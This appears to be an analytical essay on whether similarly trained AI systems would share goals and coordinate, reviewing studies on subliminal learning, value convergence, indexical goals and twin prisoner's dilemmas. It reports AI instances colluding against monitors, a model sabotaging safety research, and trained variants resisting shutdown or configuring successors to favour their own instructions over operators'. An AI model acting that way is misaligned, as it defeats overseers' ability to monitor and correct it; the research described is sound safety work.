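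*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, October 2026) showed that shared starting weights are not strictly necessary for subliminal learning. The researchers used small Pythia models, for which they could vary the starting weights and the order of the pretraining data separately. They counted the students that named the teacher's favourite animal with a higher probability than any control student did, and measured the gain for those students.

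| Teacher's and student's base models | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row shows more transfer than chance would produce, but the effect is far smaller between different models. Tang and colleagues also tried a method in which the student writes the text and learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. With this method, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage, and a preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. However, the teacher's probabilities include those for animal names, so the training signal is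 not really unrelated to the trait. When the researchers removed animal names from a version of this method, almost nothing passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it only when they trained a small add-on to the model, a common technique called LoRA, and not when they adjusted all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. In one setting, the student model's answers named wolves 9% of the time before training. After training, the rate was 50% with the system prompt used in training and 13% with no system prompt. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they adjusted all the weights, though in a very small model.

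A student model may also copy its teacher's preference inexactly. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 animals, 30 cities and 30 colours, and found that the student's preference for things similar to the teacher's favourite also rose, often by more than its preference for the favourite itself. A developer that used its current model to write training data for a new version could therefore pass on a general leaning without the exact preference.

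The important case for Hubinger's argument is a developer that filters a misaligned model's output and then trains a successor on it. Filtering might not remove the misalignment if the successor starts from the same base model. The results for number lists suggest that much less would transfer if the developer pretrained the successor from scratch. The detailed experiments mostly concern favourite animals, and a goal that a model pursues over long tasks may be harder to transfer than the answer to one question.

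### Successive generations

Developers usually want a new model to be more capable than the last one, but they may not try to keep everything else the same. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports 51,906 trials in which 25 models from seven developers played 38 games from experimental economics. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Affonso's version, both get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Most games ran for ten rounds, and the models were told how many there would be.

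Cooperation fell across OpenAI's small models, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. It rose across Google's Flash models, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8% for Gemini 3. Anthropic's four larger models, from versions 4.5 and 4.6 of Claude, cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time, but these versions were closely related.

Affonso's headline figure for OpenAI is a 33-fold fall in cooperation from GPT-4o Mini to the still smaller GPT-5 Nano, which cooperated only 1.5% of the time. Part of that fall probably reflects model size, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. The fall among the Mini models is harder to explain by size, and these models all faced the same kinds of opponent.

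Some of the other comparisons are less fair because the models faced different opponents. Sixteen of the models, most of them small, played against each other as well as against fixed strategies such as always defecting. The nine larger models played only fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination of game and strategy. Cooperation depends on the opponent. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated but 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 30 percentage points less than its larger ones, and some of that gap may come from the difference in opponents.

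Premise 2 is therefore only moderately strong for successive generations. A developer that reuses its data, methods and written rules for behaviour may well get a similar character each time. But the Mini and Flash results show that a trait can change a lot within two generations, and neither company had announced a change that would have led anyone to expect this.

### Models from different developers

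The best-known evidence that models from different developers acquire similar values comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They then asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders so that a habit of choosing "A" would not look like a preference.

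From these choices the researchers estimated how much utility, or value, each model placed on each outcome. Because models do not always answer consistently, the method treats utility as a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that a model prefers outcome x to outcome y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) ÷ √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the result is Φ(1), or about 84%. If one set of utilities predicts nearly all of a model's choices, its preferences are coherent.

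Larger models had more coherent preferences. For the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Mazeika and colleagues then compared the utilities that different models assigned to the outcomes. The more capable two models were, the more similar their utilities, even when the models came from different developers. The researchers suggested that overlapping pretraining data was the main cause, but did not test this by training models on separate data.

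Some of the convergence may also come from capable models understanding the questions better. A weak model that misreads some of the options will give partly random answers, which make its list look less like any other model's. Two weak models could therefore have the same leanings and still appear to differ. In that case, the shared preferences would have been there all along, but harder to detect in weak models. That would still support premise 2, but it would be weaker evidence about what will happen as models improve.

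The reward-model research, however, found that models diverged on at least one value. Christian and colleagues compared Llama and Gemma models of many sizes, and in all 21 pairings Llama leaned towards "Freedom" and Gemma towards "Love". The gap generally grew with model size. Models can become more alike across 500 varied outcomes while diverging on a particular value, because nearly every capable model may rank most of those outcomes the same way.

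Affonso's results were also mixed. Coordination scores ranged only from 0.62 to 0.85 across all the models, while cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. Success at coordination depends largely on predicting what the other player will do, so the narrow range may reflect similar abilities more than similar goals. Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma meant giving up points a player could have taken, and the models differed greatly in how often they did so.

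Even models that cooperate at similar rates can differ in when they cooperate. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 both cooperated more often than not, but in the last round, when the opponent can no longer retaliate, Gemini never cooperated and Claude did 57% of the time. Affonso suggested that Claude may value cooperation for itself while Gemini uses it to gain points, but acknowledged that Claude may just not apply the reasoning that defecting then earns more points.

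Affonso concluded that a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability does. The models' written reasoning supports this only for Anthropic, whose models explained their choices in similar terms. OpenAI's models often resembled other companies' models more than each other. When Anthropic's models were excluded, models from different developers differed no more than models from the same developer.

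Premise 2 is weakest for models from different developers. These models seem to share broad preferences, probably because they learn from much of the same text and their developers want similar assistants. They differ on particular values and on how they treat other players. Their shared preferences might be enough if a takeover required them to agree only that some outcome was very bad, but there is little evidence that they share more specific aims.

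### Whether measured preferences are goals

A preference counts as a goal only if it affects what the system does when nobody is asking about preferences. Mazeika and colleagues took a step towards testing this with open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time, though these answers were still stated preferences.

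Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran a more demanding test. They first confirmed that seven models had coherent preferences, which predicted 94% of the choices held out for testing. They then asked the models to enter a competition by writing essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations. They told each model that if its work won, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome, such as saving lives in a specific country. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Other models judged the work without knowing which outcome the writer had been promised.

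If the preferences were goals, the models should have worked harder for the outcomes they ranked highly. The judges preferred the work done for those outcomes 51.2% of the time, no better than chance, and no model showed a clear effect on any of the four tasks. The models could do better. When the researchers simply stressed how important it was to do well, the judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time.

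Zhou and Ackerman found that the models did no worse when promised no outcome at all. This counts against the objection that the models had reason to try hard for both the preferred and less preferred outcomes because many of the latter also involved saving lives. When winning would have paid for something harmful, the models' work became worse, and the judges preferred it only 40.5% of the time to work written with no promised outcome. If the models had treated the promises as fiction, a harmful promise should have made no difference.

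Preferences may influence some kinds of behaviour more than others. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier research in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed effects or none on how well they performed tasks. A model that advises thousands of people about donations could steer money towards what it prefers even if its preferences didn't affect how well it performed tasks.

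The measurement method is also a problem. *Mind the Gap* (2026) warns that forcing a choice between two options can create artificial results, because the answers depend heavily on how the question is framed. Trhlik and colleagues repeated the utility measurements with 50 outcomes in their five contexts. The broad ranking of the kinds of outcome stayed mostly the same, but the rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. A change of that size would turn a rate of ten lives for one into about 25 for one, or 4 for one.

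Most of the preferences that researchers have measured so far are therefore not goals in the sense that premise 2 needs. Models do have leanings, often similar ones, but a leaning that disappears when the task changes is unlikely to keep a group of AI systems cooperating through a long plan. The models' worse work for harmful causes is closer to a goal, because the outcome changed what they did. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the developers likely intended this shared tendency.

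## Sharing a goal and having the same kind of goal

Two AI systems can have identical weights and still have conflicting goals. Suppose two copies of a model share 100 tonnes of steel. If each wants there to be as many staples as possible, neither cares which of them gets the steel, and they would give it all to the copy with the better staple-making machine. But if each wants to make as many staples as possible itself, they compete for the steel, because whatever one uses is unavailable to the other.

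### What makes a goal indexical

The goal "as many staples as possible made by me" is indexical, meaning it refers to whoever holds it. Linguists call words such as "I" and "here" indexicals because what they refer to depends on who is speaking and where.

Let V(w, i) be the value a goal assigns to outcome w when system i holds it. The goal is indexical if V depends on i, so that the value of the same outcome can differ between holders. Suppose copy A turns 70 tonnes of steel into staples and copy B turns 30. If both want there to be as many staples as possible, the outcome is worth 100 to each. If each wants to make as many staples as possible itself, the outcome is worth 70 to A and 30 to B.

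Two systems share a goal if they rank all possible outcomes in the same order. They have the same kind of goal if the same formula V describes both. Copies of a model always have the same kind of goal, to the extent that the goal is stored in their weights, but they share it only if it isn't indexical, meaning that it doesn't refer to the system that has it. So for copies, premise 2, that systems built alike get similar goals, is true by definition only if "similar" means "of the same kind". Where premise 3 relies on shared goals to make coordination easy, having the same kind of goal isn't enough.

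Goals can also be partly indexical. A copy might value the other copy's staples half as much as its own. Copies with fully indexical goals can still cooperate. If A and B could open a mine together that neither could open alone, both could end up with more steel, though they would still disagree about how to divide it.

An instruction to one instance is part of the input and disappears when the conversation ends, so it is not a goal in this sense. Suppose one instance has to get the best price for a seller and another has to get the best price for the buyer. They will bargain hard, much as Claude agents with incompatible tasks have come into conflict. The weights behind both might encode the indexical goal "my user gets what they asked for" or the non-indexical goal "people get what they asked for". The difference would show only in unusual cases, such as when the seller's agent could save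 the buyer a lot of money at a trivial cost to the seller and nobody had told it what to do.

Aligning an AI system well may give it indexical goals. Hubinger expected AI systems to have such goals at least to the extent that they serve users who have them. If two rival shopkeepers each have a perfectly loyal assistant, the assistants' goals will conflict too.

### Humans are alike too

The first commenter on Hubinger's argument objected that if similar structure made coordination easy, humans would bargain successfully more often than they do. The commenter added that even identical systems could come into conflict if their goals were indexical, meaning that each goal is defined in terms of the system that holds it.

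The commenter also thought that humans might be more alike than AI systems will be. Evolution took enormous effort to produce humans and has since made copies with small changes, as Hubinger expects developers to do with AI systems. No other process produces humans by a different method. Parents usually try to make their children behave like them, and all humans grow up in fairly similar environments. By contrast, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, learned in a completely different environment from GPT-3. In another forum discussion, a participant similarly objected that Karnofsky's argument that similar training leads to similar aims applies even better to humans.

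Hubinger replied that he expected AI systems to be much more alike than humans are, and copies to cooperate quite effectively even if their goals were highly indexical.

The claim about similarity is right for instances of one model, which have exactly the same weights, whereas even identical twins have different brains. It is much less clear for models that different companies trained for different jobs. But greater similarity does not remove a conflict between indexical goals, and it can make one worse. The two staple makers would get along better if one wanted to make wooden pegs. Two brothers who both want to inherit the family house are in conflict because they have the same tastes.

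The claim about cooperation is more promising, but Hubinger did not say in that exchange how it would work. Copies that reason alike might make matching choices without any agreement. Another commenter suggested that agents with similar weights would tend to have similar ideas of a fair division, which would help A and B split the steel. But the commenter warned that developers might later tune each system separately to represent its own user, which could bring the disagreements back.

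In the other forum discussion, someone imagined that AI consisted of billions of digital copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, doing various jobs on servers around the world, and asked what would happen if the copies decided that they should be in charge. The participant who had raised the objection doubted that they would decide anything collectively, because it isn't trivial to cooperate even with a near-copy of oneself. Most copies would probably end up working for the people who had made them or who worked most closely with them. If so, a system's working relationships could matter more than its similarity to other systems, which would count against premise 4.

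However, natural selection shaped von Neumann's brain, and he had lived his whole life as one person, so each copy would start out as self-interested as he was. An AI system has no such history, so whether it favours itself over its copies depends on what its training rewarded.

### Hamilton's rule

Biologists have a precise account of when evolution makes one organism help another at its own expense. The British biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in the 1960s that natural selection can favour such help when

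r × b > c,

where b is the benefit to the recipient, c is the cost to the helper, and r is how closely the two are related. Biologists measure b and c by their effect on reproduction. For the comparison with AI, r can be read as how much the helper counts the other's gain, from 0 for not at all to 1 for as much as its own.

Suppose an act of help gives the recipient 5 and takes 2 from the helper. Selection favours helping only if r × 5 is more than 2, so r must be above 0.4. Full siblings have an r of 0.5, which makes the gain worth 2.5 to the helper, so selection favours helping. Half-siblings have an r of 0.25, which makes it worth only 1.25, so selection favours not helping. Clones have an r of 1 and should help whenever the recipient gains more than the helper loses.

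In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) tested Hamilton's rule on simulated robots that foraged for food. The robots worked in groups of eight over 500 generations, according to Scientific American's *Robots Evolve to Look Out for Their Own*. The researchers varied how much a robot lost by helping and how much the others gained. They also varied how closely the robots in a group were related, from clones to the equivalent of siblings or cousins to unrelated robots. They created each new generation by mixing the digital genes of the successful robots and adding mutations. Hamilton's rule always predicted the minimum relatedness at which altruism evolved.

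Clones help each other because of how selection works, and resemblance alone would not be enough, so being perfect clones does not by itself give AI copies an r of 1. Suppose a gene makes an animal give up 2 units of fitness so that its clone gains 5. The clone certainly carries the same gene, so copies of the gene gain 3 overall and become more common. A rival gene that made its carrier keep the 2 would spread more slowly. The animal doesn't need to recognise its clone or care about it for any reason it could explain.

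Training a model with rewards usually works differently. Suppose instance A gives up 2 points of reward so that instance B can gain 5. If the developer rewards each instance only for its own result, training makes A's choice less likely in future because it lowered A's reward. B's high score reinforces whatever B did, such as accepting the help. Both instances then receive the same updated weights, so no lineage of helpful copies can outgrow a lineage of selfish ones.

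The developer can change this by changing the reward. If A's reward is its own score plus r times B's score, helping changes A's reward by (r × 5) − 2. This is Hamilton's rule again, except that the developer chooses r.

| How the developer rewards A | r | Effect of helping on A's reward |
|---|---|---|
| A's own score only | 0 | −2 |
| A's score plus half of B's | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| The total for the team | 1 | +3 |
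| A's score minus B's, as in a contest | −1 | −7 |

Training may produce a goal that only correlates with the reward, so a model may not learn to weigh others' success as the reward does. A model trained on team rewards might learn to help its copies, or it might learn to help whoever is on its team, including people. Rewarding a model for others' success therefore teaches it to favor its copies only if those others are always copies.

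### Which instances share a reward

*Fitness-Seekers*, by Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, describes an indexical goal that training might plausibly produce. A reward-seeking model wants high reward on its current episode, which is the set of actions that share a reward. Redwood Research calls actions "terminal allies" if they unconditionally work towards the same thing. For a reward-seeking model, all the actions in an episode are terminal allies, even if they occur in several conversations that the developer scores together. Another instance with its own reward is not a terminal ally, even though it has the same weights.

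Suppose a developer asks one instance of a model to write code and another to check the code for sabotage. If the checker earns its own reward for accurate reports, it gains nothing by covering for the writer, and doing so could earn it a low reward if the case is a training example. Redwood Research therefore expects such a model to report its own copy, at least while developers can confirm that the report is right. If the sabotage is too subtle for developers to confirm, the checker may not expect a reward for reporting it. The writer might also persuade the checker to cover for it by promising a reward after a takeover.

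A small change in the goal could change the result. A model that wants to stay in use, rather than to get reward, might reason that reporting its copy would lead the developer to withdraw them both. These are predictions about idealised systems, and Redwood Research expects real ones to have messier motives. But they show that two copies with equally selfish goals might expose or protect each other, depending on what they want for themselves.

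Other kinds of training may encourage models to care about their copies. In a forum comment, the AI safety researcher Meinke argued that an agent has an incentive to identify with other instances of itself if it has to send out copies as sub-agents, or carry on from a summary after its working memory fills up. He thought developers currently use this kind of training much more than training in which agents compete. The effect should depend on how the developer assigns rewards. If sub-agents write a program together, a single reward for the finished program gives them all a stake in each other's work. Rewarding each part separately gives better information about which actions worked, but penalises an agent that neglects its own part to help with another.

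Meinke also pointed to an experiment in which a model that had learned to exploit flaws in its reward then sabotaged research into preventing such behaviour. He thought the model was trying to make reward easier to get for future instances, which he took as mild evidence that its goal extended beyond its own episode. The researchers had set out to create a model that exploited its rewards, so we can't infer from the result how often ordinary training would produce such a goal.

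### Selection among groups of copies

Developers and markets could also select among whole groups of copies. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered emulations, or software copies of human brains. An owner could save an emulation at its most alert, start a fresh copy for every short task and delete the copy afterwards. This might multiply the emulation's output several times, but only if the copies were willing to be deleted. Shulman expected groups of emulations that would sacrifice themselves for a common aim to outbid more self-concerned ones for computing power, until they made up most of the population.

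Some people might already have the right attitude to become such copies. Shulman cites a survey in which philosophers considered a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives. However, the question was about a later version of the same person, and caring about such "copy-descendants" is different from caring about "copy-siblings", which split off from the same original and now lead separate lives.

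Shulman argued that the first attitude could still lead to the second. Suppose emulation A makes copies B and C and cares equally about both. If B can give C a benefit of 5 at a cost of 2, A wants B to do it, because their combined gain is 3. If B cares only about itself, it will refuse. A therefore has a reason to train B and C to care about each other as much as about themselves.

An AI developer is often in A's position. A company that runs a thousand instances on one project wants each to help the others whenever that helps the project. But when one instance prepares the company's accounts and another audits them, the company wants the auditor to have no loyalty to its copy. If both run on the same weights, training for teamwork may make the audit worse. Market pressure gives developers a reason to produce cooperative copies, but it doesn't require those copies to cooperate against their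 owners. A commenter on *The Artificial Self*, a 2026 work on AI identity, similarly argued that instances coordinate well mainly in groups designed for it, such as teams of coding agents with a common task.

### What a model counts as itself

An indexical goal leaves open what "me" refers to. If a model wants "my staples" and takes "me" to mean this conversation, it competes with its copies for steel. If "me" means its weights, every instance's staples count equally and the conflict disappears. If "me" means its model family, staples made by a successor with different weights count too. Changing only what a model counts as itself can therefore turn goals of the same kind into a shared goal.

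*Different senses in which two AIs can be the same* lists more possibilities, including a shared pretraining run, memory or reward. *The Pando Problem* observes that the same weights could support both a polite assistant called Claude and a sneaky character called Fraud. Weights are therefore not the obvious way to decide whether two AIs are the same, since Claude might have little reason to regard Fraud as itself. *The Artificial Self* reports that telling an AI system to adopt a different scale of identity can change its behaviour as much as giving it a different goal.

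Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained identities into models instead of describing them in a prompt. They made five variants of each of five open-weight models and taught each variant a different meaning of "I": its weights, the running instance, the model family, its goal or its preferences. Each variant learned from 1,200 short questions and answers about what it is, what would count as the same self and when that self would end. The researchers removed any answer that expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgement, so the training data contained no suggestion that a model should protect itself.

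They then told each variant that a maintainer wanted to permanently end one of these things without changing the variant's performance, and asked it to approve or decline. Variants declined more often than the original models when the change would end the thing they identified with. The rate of declining rose by 52 percentage points for the running instance, 45 for weights, 27 for the family, 24 for preferences and 8 for the goal. Most variants became more willing to give up the other things, so the training had not made them more protective in general.

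In further tests, the researchers told the models about another deployment with the same weights, memories, goal and preferences, and asked whether it was them. They also asked the models to approve being shut down and replaced, either by that deployment or by an unrelated model, and to approve an extra copy of themselves that served no purpose. Finally, the models had to choose how to train their own successor. The table gives the average percentages over the five models.

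| What "I" means | Calls the identical deployment itself | Accepts replacement by it | Accepts replacement by an unrelated model | Approves an extra copy | Trains successor as its continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | under 1 | 47 | 58 | 15 | 4 |
| Weights | 70 | 74 | 18 | 53 | 11 |
| Family | 39 | 74 | 28 | 42 | 48 |
| Goal | 80 | 95 | 52 | 43 | 44 |
| Preferences | 83 | 84 | 13 | 45 | 43 |
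| Running instance | 0 | 11 | 5 | 24 | 10 |

The answers about whether the deployment was "me" are partly recitation, since the weights variant was trained on data saying that anything with the same weights was itself. The answers about replacement show more than recitation. The weights variant usually refused to let a maintainer delete its weights, but usually accepted deletion if an identical deployment would carry on. All 20 variants whose self could exist in several places at once accepted replacement by the identical deployment more readily than by the unrelated model. These variants treated a copy's survival as nearly as good as their own, as we would expect if r were high.

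Approval for extra copies rose on average, but in Google's Gemma it fell from 69% before the training to at most 12% afterwards, whatever identity the model had learned. Before the training, the other four models almost never approved an extra copy, partly because OpenAI's gpt-oss refused to decide in 28 of 32 attempts and the researchers counted refusals as disapproval.

The question about successors comes closest to a choice between an AI system's own kind and people. A model could train its successor as its continuation, as a separate individual that followed the operator, or as one that put the old model's instructions above the operator's. The original models chose the successor that followed the operator 96% of the time. Variants that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose it only 41% to 46% of the time, and 8% to 17% of the time they chose the one that put their own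 instructions first. The models were told only that the operator had asked for a successor and that they were deciding how to configure it, so making the successor a continuation did not break an explicit order, although Hao and Ho describe the models as acting against the operator's instruction.

All of these results come from choices in imagined situations, and Hao and Ho trained each variant only once. The copy in their scenarios also had the same memories and context as the model, whereas instances that come into conflict at work usually have different users and tasks. To measure r directly, researchers could give a model a task and a chance to earn points, then let it give up 2 points so that an instance with a different user could gain 5. The original models' answers give little reason to expect that they would do this out of regard for themselves, since they almost never recognised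 even an identical copy as "me". But developers could change that without meaning to. Hao and Ho note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's public documents on how their models should behave do not settle what a model's "I" refers to.

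## How similar systems could coordinate without an agreement

AI systems that reason alike might choose matching actions even if similar training gave them conflicting goals, so part of premise 3 would still hold. Philosophers and game theorists usually study this idea with a prisoner's dilemma in which each player faces a near copy of itself.

### The prisoner's dilemma against a near copy

Game theorists write T for the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector. Affonso used the values 5, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose A and B play once, choose at the same time and care only about their own points. A gets more by defecting, whatever B does: 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same holds for B, so both defect and get 1, although both would have got 3 by cooperating.

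Now suppose B is a near copy of A, and let p be the chance that B chooses as A does. If A cooperates, it can expect

p × R + (1 − p) × S = 3p.

If A defects, it can expect

p × P + (1 − p) × T = 5 − 4p.

Cooperating is better when 3p is greater than 5 − 4p, which means

p > (T − S) ÷ ((T − S) + (R − P)) = 5/7, or about 0.71.

If p is 0.6, A expects 1.8 points from cooperating and 2.6 from defecting. If p is 0.9, it expects 2.7 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting.

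This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, in which an agent chooses the action that would give it reason to expect the best outcome. A's choice has no effect on B, but it is evidence of what B is choosing. In the 1980s the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter reached the same conclusion for perfectly matched players. If all the players are rational and know this about each other, they should all give the same answer to the same problem. Either everyone cooperates or everyone defects, so each player should choose whichever is better. Hofstadter called this superrationality. It assumes that p is 1, and the threshold extends the idea to imperfect copies.

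Causal decision theorists reject the argument because they judge a choice only by what it causes. Let q be the chance that B cooperates, which A cannot influence. Cooperating gives A 3q points on average, and defecting gives it 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q, which is always higher by 1 + q. Learning that B is a perfect copy may change A's estimate of q, but defecting still scores higher, so a causal decision theorist defects at any p, even 1.

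Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2018, treats a decision as the output of a computation that may be running in more than one place. The agent picks the output that would have the best results if every instance of the computation gave it. If A and B run the same computation, they must give the same output, so A cooperates. If B is only a near copy, A still cooperates as long as B runs enough of the same reasoning. A does not cooperate if their choices match only because some outside influence pushes both players the same way, since a different choice by A would then leave B's choice unchanged.

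### Which theory language models follow

The dispute closely resembles one over Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor has put $1,000 in an open box and either $1 million or nothing in a closed one. The closed box contains the million only if the predictor expected the player to take that box alone. Evidential decision theorists take only the closed box because doing so is strong evidence that it contains the million. Causal decision theorists take both because their choice can't change what is already in the closed box.

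Language models tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem. According to *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, a 2026 LessWrong post, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models were more likely to do so. In an informal test in 2025, every model took one box. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7 in which Anthropic also found that more capable models had more favourable attitudes to evidential decision theory. If the trend continues, more capable systems may be more willing to cooperate with their copies. But the research group Epoch AI, which publishes models' scores on a decision theory test, leaves questions about attitudes out of the score because they have no objectively correct answers. Models could therefore become more skilled at decision theory without all favouring the same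 theory.

Training can also push the other way. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports this shift in Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, after reward training in games against a copy with the same weights and prompt. Both players got 1 point if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one cooperated, it lost 1 point and the other gained 2. Each player was therefore choosing whether to give up 1 point so that its copy would gain 2.

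If both copies cooperate with the same probability c, each gets c points on average, so the best policy for them to share is to always cooperate. But whatever its copy does, an instance gets one point more by defecting than by cooperating. As with helping between copies, rewarding each instance only for its own points would therefore tend to strengthen defection, which may explain the result.

### Cooperation based on a measure of similarity

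*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) avoids the philosophical dispute by considering a game in which two people each submit a program to play for them. Before choosing, each program receives a number that indicates, usually with some random error, how differently the two programs make this decision. Because each person's choice of program affects the number the other program receives, even a causal decision theorist may have a reason to submit a program that cooperates with similar programs.

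Suppose cooperating gives the other player 3 points, while defecting gives the defector 1. Each player's program cooperates if the number it sees is no higher than the program's threshold. That number is the gap between the two programs' thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, the number is never higher than 1, so both programs always cooperate and each player gets 3 points.

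Now suppose A's owner lowers A's threshold to 0.9, which creates a gap of 0.1. A will defect 20% of the time, which raises its score by 0.2 points on average. But B will now defect 10% of the time, which lowers A's score by 0.3 points. A's average falls from 3 to 2.9, and B's owner would do no better by making the same change. The two programs are in equilibrium, meaning that neither owner can gain by changing only their own program.

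According to the main theorem, an outcome is an equilibrium under some measure of how different the players are if it gives each player at least as much as it could secure if the other player did its worst. A single number for this difference can therefore support the same range of outcomes as letting programs read each other's entire code.

Some of these outcomes favor one player. A second theorem shows that, under several conditions, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff. The game must be symmetric, and each action must add a fixed amount to each player's payoff regardless of what the other player does. The measure must treat both players alike, be lowest for copies and reveal little about programs that are very different.

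The theorems show that cooperation is possible but don't guarantee it. Cooperation requires the measure to be credible and informative, and mutual defection remains an equilibrium however good the measure is. Learning to cooperate is also hard, because a program that cooperates with similar programs does well only if the other program already does the same.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested this with neural networks in a more complex prisoner's dilemma, where full cooperation gave each player −1 and full defection gave each −5. When two networks started from random weights and took turns learning to do well against each other, they usually ended up defecting. The researchers then pretrained the networks to cooperate with copies and defect against random opponents. These networks reached partial cooperation in 26 of 28 runs, and the average payoff across all 28 runs was about −2.77. Similar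 systems may therefore need particular training before they can use their similarity to cooperate.

### Telling models how similar their partner is

Kundu and colleagues tested whether language models already cooperate on this basis. Nine models played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The researchers instructed each model to maximise its own points and told it that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own, varying X from 0 to 100.

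When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected nearly every time. When the prompt included a similarity score, six models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, each reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of its answers, but never at higher scores. GPT-4o mixed its choices throughout.

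The threshold depends on what a model expects from a partner that does not match its choice. If that partner does the opposite, the earlier formula gives a threshold of 75%. But most of the models that used the score this way assumed that such a partner would defect. Cooperating then gives 2 points with probability X and otherwise nothing, while defecting always gives 1 point. Cooperation is therefore better when X is above 50%.

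The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated out of self-interest. Individual gain was important at every level of similarity, while concern for the players' total welfare was mostly absent. Arguments like Hofstadter's became more common as the similarity score rose, and for some models appeared in up to 96% of answers. This is good evidence that some current models can cooperate without shared goals when told they are similar.

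It is less clear whether the models can judge when similarity matters. In another test, the researchers told them that the similarity score came from comparing sequences of random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 generally treated these scores as irrelevant, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. Three models in the main experiment also cooperated when told that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Some models cooperated much less when the prompt described the same information as a difference rather than a similarity.

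Kundu and colleagues also calculated real similarity scores for pairs of models from their answers to existing tests, then had the models play each other. Mutual cooperation gave each player 2 points, and mutual defection gave each 1. Players averaged about 1.7 points when the scores were based on moral dilemmas or personality questions. They averaged 1.02 when the scores were based on very hard exam questions, on which the models' answers often differed, and 1.43 when the scores were based on problems like Newcomb's, which seem more relevant to the decision.

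### Telling models that they face a copy

A model may know that its partner is a copy of itself without knowing whether the copy will choose the same action. Kundu and colleagues mention an experiment in which Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026) found that cooperation depended on whether models expected their partners to reason as they did, not on whether they were the same model.

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) told models that they were playing against themselves in a public goods game, a version of the prisoner's dilemma with many possible levels of cooperation. In each of 20 rounds, each player received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally, so in a two-player game, each point a player contributed returned 0.8 points to that player and gave 0.8 to the other.

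GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. In some games the researchers told each model that it was playing "another AI agent", and in others they falsely told it that it was playing itself. They also instructed models to prioritise collective welfare or their own payoff, or gave them only the rules. The table shows how many more points per round a model contributed, on average, when it was told it was playing itself.

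| Wording and instruction to both players | GPT-4o | Sonnet 4 | Llama 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wording, collective welfare | −2.3 | −0.4 | −1.1 | −2.8 |
| First wording, rules only | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| First wording, own payoff | +3.0 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +2.6 |
| Second wording, collective welfare | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Second wording, rules only | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
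| Second wording, own payoff | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

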